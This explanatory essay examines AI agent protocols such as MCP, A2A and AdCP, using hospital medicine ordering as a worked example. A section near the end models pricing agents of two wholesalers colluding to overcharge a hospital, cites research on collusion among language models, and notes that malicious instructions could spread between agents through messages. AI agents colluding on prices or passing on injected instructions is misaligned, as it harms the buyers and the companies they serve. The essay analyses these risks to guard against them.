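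An early standard can also lock in a poor design. So far, the maintainers of MCP and A2A have been willing to correct theirs, even after many developers had adopted them. MCP dropped its sessions, and A2A renamed its task states. But every correction creates the version mismatches that make calls fail, and these mismatches get more expensive as more companies connect. A hospital that expects further changes should name a protocol version in its contract and say who pays for upgrades.

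Online advertising is a useful test because agents there already have two rival protocols. Several advertising-technology companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025. One of its founders said in Marketing Brew's *Ad-tech companies are looking to standardize agentic AI media buying* (2025) that the industry needed a shared approach to avoid fragmentation. The industry's existing standards body, IAB Tech Lab, has its own set of protocols, AAMP. PPC Land's *Rival agentic ad protocols overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab says* reports that, by IAB Tech Lab's count, the two overlap on 13 functions, including price negotiation and human approval before any money is spent.

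Communication through MCP and A2A is also on that list, so agreeing on the general protocols didn't prevent a split over what buyers and sellers say through them. Medicine orders could split in the same way if two groups of wholesalers each define their own order form.

A shared standard can still save a lot of work. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, estimates that custom connections for deals with sellers' platforms take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 with a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). If a second standard also took 50 days, supporting both would take 100 days, still far less than building custom connections. This is one executive's estimate, and he also thinks that neither of the industry's two agent protocols runs at scale yet.

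AdExchanger's *The fastest path to agentic AI in advertising isn't reinvention* argues for putting the advertising industry's existing data formats inside MCP and A2A messages instead of inventing new ones. This seems the best approach for medicines too, because hospitals and wholesalers already have product catalogues, and agreeing on which one to use is easier than agreeing on a new vocabulary.

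### Who benefits from an open protocol

With an open protocol, the hospital can replace its agent without rebuilding its connection to every wholesaler. Under30CEO points out that this weakens a vendor's hold on its customers, since a vendor has little reason to keep prices low when it knows switching is expensive. The vendor still keeps some hold, because the hospital's past orders, prompts and approval rules may be stored in its system in a form that no other agent can use.

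The companies that write an open protocol can also gain from it. Agentic Resource Discovery was written mainly by employees of Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, according to Branscombe. Its search services can influence which wholesalers a hospital considers. In advertising, a watchdog group called publishers' representation in AdCP "insufficient", according to Marketing Brew. Digiday's *Inside the debate over agentic advertising and standards* reports that the body now overseeing AdCP plans an elected board of 40, but critics in the article warn that such protocols may only move power from one set of companies to another.

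The spread of MCP to Huawei and Alibaba supports the more optimistic view. Huawei runs its platform on its own processors and operating system, so adopting an American company's protocol did not make it dependent on American hardware. AI Central stresses that this freedom also limits enforcement. Adopters of MCP and A2A need no licence or certificate, so the protocols' creators have no authority over how anyone uses them. This means no one can expel a dishonest wholesaler from A2A or take it away from the hospital.

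Each protocol also settles only a few things, which makes it easy to adopt. Few developers used FIPA's much fuller definitions of messages, which suggests that specifying more can discourage adoption. But a company then has to combine several of these protocols. Google's *Developer’s Guide to AI Agent Protocols* (Saboo and Overholt, 2026) uses a restaurant's wholesale order to introduce six.

Even six protocols leave out how to decide which agent's work takes priority. Julie Linn Teigland of the professional services firm EY gives TechTarget the example of a salesperson who updates one customer record, which sets off work for agents in billing, forecasting and perhaps personnel. The company has to decide which goes first. A single rule for every company would be hard to write, so leaving this out of a general protocol is reasonable, provided buyers realise they have to supply the rule themselves.

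### Collusion and failures that spread

Making it easier for agents to coordinate isn't always good for everyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) names collusion, miscoordination and conflict as the three main ways groups of agents can fail. It also warns about network effects, through which a fault in one agent can spread to others.

Suppose two wholesalers pay €20 a box for the tablets. When they compete, they charge €22 and split the hospital's weekly order of 200 boxes, so each earns €200. If their agents agree on €27 instead, each earns €700 and the hospital pays €1,000 more every week. A wholesaler that secretly charges a few cents less wins the whole order and earns about €1,400 once, after which the two go back to competing. With *p* as the chance that another order follows, the choices are worth:

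```
Keep to €27:     700 / (1 − p)
Undercut once:   1,400 + 200p / (1 − p)
```

Keeping to the high price pays more when *p* is above 7/12, or about 58 per cent, by the same arithmetic that made honest trade worthwhile earlier. Repeated dealing helps a wholesaler keep its word to the hospital, but it also helps two wholesalers keep a price-fixing agreement with each other. A court wouldn't enforce that agreement, but software holding both companies' deposits could.

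One reply is that sellers can collude without a protocol, for instance by matching each other's published prices. Another is that open discovery brings in more sellers. With three wholesalers sharing the order, the threshold rises to about 74 per cent, and with ten to about 93 per cent, because each wholesaler has more to gain by undercutting the others. A hospital that orders every week may exceed even that, so competition alone may not prevent collusion.

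Enforced rules may help more. Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which public governance rules cut collusion among language models from 50 to 5.6 per cent. Those rules came from a system built for the purpose. A2A and MCP have nothing similar, so a group of hospitals or a competition authority would have to add the rules and get sellers to accept them.

Failures can spread through shared software. If ten companies connect each pair through a separate adapter, a bug in one adapter affects only that pair, but a bug in a software kit they all use can affect all 45 pairs. A malicious instruction could also spread from agent to agent through messages. The ICO warns of both dangers, according to Legal 500.

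With common software, one repair can also fix every connection, and the foundation gives maintainers a shared process for issuing it. But companies have to install the repair, and the delay before A2A's software kits supported version 1.0 suggests that some will take months. In the meantime, each company needs limits that work even when the other side's agent is faulty. For example, a wholesaler could refuse any order more than three times a hospital's usual size until a person confirms it, which would stop a bad instruction from emptying the warehouse.
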